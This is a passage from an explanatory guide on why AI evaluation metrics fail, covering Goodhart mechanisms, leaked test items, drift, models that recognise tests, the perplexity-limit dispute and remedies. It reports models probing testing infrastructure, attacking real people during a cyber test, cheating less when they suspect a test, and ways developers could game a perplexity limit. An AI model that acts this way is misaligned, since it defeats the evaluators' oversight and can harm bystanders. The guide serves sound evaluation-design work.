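Choosing the version with the highest M therefore selects partly for a good G and partly for lucky noise. Suppose 20 versions of the agency's assistant all wrongly refuse 2% of eligible people, and each is tested on its own set of 400 enquiries. A typical version will make 8 wrong refusals, but the best of the 20 will make only about 3, or 0.8%. If the agency launches that version, the rate will go back to 2%. Testing it again on new enquiries would reveal this, but not if the new enquiries share a flaw with the old ones, for instance because staff wrote all of them in fluent English.

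The damage this does depends on how often the noise is extreme. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed noise does little harm because the top scorers are still better than average, though not as good as they look. But if very large errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers can go with worse systems. A bug that sometimes makes a scoring program give huge marks to empty answers could have this effect.

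The extremal mechanism occurs when a metric reaches values at which its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. The agency might test versions of the assistant that average between 15 and 25 words per sentence and find that people understand the versions with shorter sentences better. If it then picks the version with the shortest sentences, it may get one that averages 6 words because it leaves out conditions such as "if you live alone". The earlier tests would not have revealed this problem because they covered only versions with longer sentences.

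In the causal mechanism, someone changes the metric directly without improving the goal. The assistant adds a link to the official rule when it has found the rule, so its correct answers tend to include a link. If the developers make it add a link to every answer, the share of answers with links rises to 100% but accuracy doesn't change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training. Informative answers are often longer, so a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

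The adversarial mechanism involves someone with a different goal from the evaluator's. If the agency paid its red teamers for each failure they found, it might receive the same failure worded fifty ways. The adversary can also be the system under test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. If the model had managed to change its result, the score would no longer have measured its ability to do the task.

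*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that as people optimise harder, the regressional mechanism tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A metric that works in a low-stakes pilot can therefore stop being informative once contracts or bonuses depend on the score.

### Leaked questions and full marks

A metric can also fail when nobody is trying to raise it, for example when test items get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose the agency publishes its 2,000 enquiries with the correct answers so that claimants' groups can check them, and a year later a supplier trains a new model on text from the web. If that model would get 90% right without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to half the enquiries, it scores 95% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90%), and its error rate appears to be 5% instead of 10%.

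The agency can check for this by writing fresh enquiries and comparing the model's scores on the old and fresh sets. A lower score on the fresh set isn't proof, because the new enquiries may be harder. To test for that, the agency can run both sets on an older model, trained before the agency published anything. If the older model's score falls as much on the fresh set, the new enquiries are probably harder.

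A benchmark is saturated when scores have reached its ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. A score of 98% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match the answer key on questions where the key is wrong.

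A saturated test can't show which of two good systems is better, but it may still be worth running. If every version of the assistant answers every enquiry in a basic set correctly, the set is useless for choosing between versions, though it will still catch a future update that breaks something basic.

### Changes in users and rules

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs, outputs or performance. It can make an old test result wrong even if nobody modifies the system.

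Suppose the assistant makes severe errors in 0.05% of its answers to employees and 0.4% of its answers to self-employed people, whose cases are more complicated. If self-employed people send 10% of the enquiries, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.4% = 0.085%

which is under the board's limit of 0.1%. Then a large local employer closes, many people start working for themselves, and their share rises to 30%. The rate is now 0.155%, or 15 to 16 severe errors in 10,000 enquiries a month. The agency's test would still give 0.085%, because its enquiries keep the old mix.

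Changes in the law can also make the answer key wrong. If Parliament raises the income limit for a benefit and nobody updates the key, the test counts correct new answers as errors and outdated ones as correct, so an assistant that still applies the old limit would score higher than one that applies the new limit.

### Models that recognise a test

Most of the calculations in earlier sections assumed that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluators can no longer take this for granted with the most advanced models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model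 behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a test result. Suppose one model never takes forbidden shortcuts, while another takes them in 10% of runs except when it suspects a test. If the second model never suspected a test, its chance of completing 100 test runs without a shortcut would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record would practically rule it out. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would take shortcuts in only 0.4% of them and would get a clean record 67% of the time. An evaluator who initially thought they were equally likely to be testing either model would then, after a clean record, still have to assign a 40% probability to its being the second.

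A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore separates evaluation awareness (recognising a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same either way). Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of evaluation awareness were connected to a choice the model made. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

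The few experiments on this question have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempts models to cheat, saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single test and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

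*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting the results in opposite directions. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might proceed despite a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

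A test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and an evaluator who doesn't know which can't correct the score. Bad behaviour should still count, though, when the model thought nothing was real. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do the same thing outside one.

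### The dispute over perplexity

As benchmarks saturate and models recognise tests, some developers have looked for a measure of capability that would stay informative for longer. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Evaluators can then give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that came next. Over N tokens,

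loss = −(1 / N) × sum of ln p

perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Pachocki published this measure for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, using a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

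Pachocki wants to compare developers by perplexity and use it as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pachocki accepts that publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

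Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up well as a sign of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects efficiency gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, among other things, and pretraining loss doesn't depend on it.

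There is good evidence for the first objection. Lorica points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a loss limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed GPT-5.2. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

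*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of gaming a metric. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model would give zero probability to every token containing a Z, its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but a company could also change how it splits text into tokens, or train for something other than predicting the next token, and then it isn't clear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if someone later broke or lifted the limit.

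They still think the proposal would do more good than harm. Even a temporary limit would give people more time, a third party could build a shared test set, and what perplexity leaves out is a reason to add other limits. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak link to tests that people can act on, and the unknown lower bound on perplexity.

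The two scientists therefore disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. But the point about incentives would still apply if other measurements were added, unless they covered reinforcement learning well. Developers have so far mostly wanted their models to predict text better, so they have had little reason to make perplexity look worse than it is. A limit would give them a reason, and perplexity's good record dates from before that incentive existed.

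### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is a held-out test, which the developers never see. The invented agency could keep 4,000 enquiries secret and draw 400 of them at random for each new version. This protects against leaks and makes it harder to tune the assistant to the test, but it also prevents claimants' groups from checking the enquiries. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) warns that secrecy raises problems of fairness and transparency. The agency could reduce these problems by letting one outside reviewer read the full set and by publishing each batch after its last use. A model can still recognise a test when the questions are secret, so evaluators also need cases that look like real use. The most realistic cases come from real users, whose privacy evaluators then have to protect.

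Manheim also suggests choosing metrics after the work is done, so that nobody can aim for them. That conflicts with the rule that an organisation should set its pass limits before testing. The agency can satisfy both by having its testers choose the metrics and limits in advance, file them with the board, and withhold some of them from the developers until the results are in.

Several complementary metrics are harder to distort than one. A developer who hides the helpline number will raise the count of resolved enquiries but not the share of answers that reviewers judge correct. More metrics take more resources to run and raise more false alarms, and they add little if they share a weakness, such as five benchmarks drawn from the same websites, which can all leak into training data at once.

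*Embedded Agency* describes a less familiar option, quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the best few candidates instead of taking the top one. Suppose the metric overrates 20 versions by an average of half a point, or 10 points in total. In the worst case, all 10 points fall on the top-scoring version, and an agency that picks it overestimates its quality by 10 points. If the agency picks at random from the top four instead, the expected overestimate is at most 10 / 4 = 2.5 points. The agency gives up some quality if the metric was right, and it may struggle to justify a random choice to a minister.

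The best check on a test is to compare its results with what happens in use. Suppose the agency's test indicates at most 10 severe errors a month, and a survey suggests that one in three affected people ring the helpline. Staff should hear of about 3 cases a month at most. If they record 9 in one month, the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1%, so the test is probably missing some errors, or the users have changed. OpenAI is starting to do something similar by tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found between tests and production. However, evidence from use arrives only after people have been harmed, and few reports may mean only that people believed the wrong answer.

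### Reviewing and retiring metrics

These checks are easy to postpone, so the agency needs to schedule the review. Item 1.2 of the Measure function in NIST's Playbook covers regular assessment of whether metrics are still appropriate. It advises checking whether results carry over to other settings, using reports of errors and incidents to judge whether existing metrics are sufficient, and developing new ones when they aren't. The Australian standard's *Statement 12* likewise recommends reconsidering metrics (criterion 42) and verifying them (criterion 43). Neither document gives an interval, but the agency could hold a review every three months and whenever it changes the model, the benefit rules change or someone reports a severe error.

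| Step in the review | What the agency does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Check the scoring | Plants known errors, correct answers and "I can't tell" replies, and sees whether the program classes each one correctly | Criterion 43 |
| Check the sample | Compares the mix of test enquiries with last month's real ones, and updates the answer key | Item 1.2 |
| Check against use | Compares the test's error rate with helpline reports and complaints | Item 1.2 |
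| Check the choice | Asks whether each metric still affects a decision, and whether any incident falls outside all of them | Item 1.2 and criterion 42 |
| Decide | Keeps, repairs, adds or retires each metric, and records why | Item 1.2 and criterion 42 |

The right metrics also depend on how long the system has been in use. Before launch, the agency relied on invented enquiries because it had nothing else. A year later, it may have records of thousands of real conversations and the results of its regional trial, and some of the early measures that stood in for this evidence will no longer be worth the staff time.

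Replacing a metric makes new results hard to compare with old ones. If the old test gave 98% and a harder replacement gives 85%, people may conclude that the assistant has got worse even if it hasn't. Running both tests on the same two or three versions of the assistant avoids this by showing readers how the scores correspond, though it takes extra staff time. The agency should also keep the old enquiries and answers in case it needs to investigate a past decision.

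Managers may also want to retire a metric because they dislike its results. The people who gain from a pass shouldn't make the decision, and the written reason should concern the metric itself: leaked test items, scores that have reached a ceiling, a change in users, or a poor match with incidents. If the current version of the system has just failed the test under review, the failure should stand until that version passes the replacement test.
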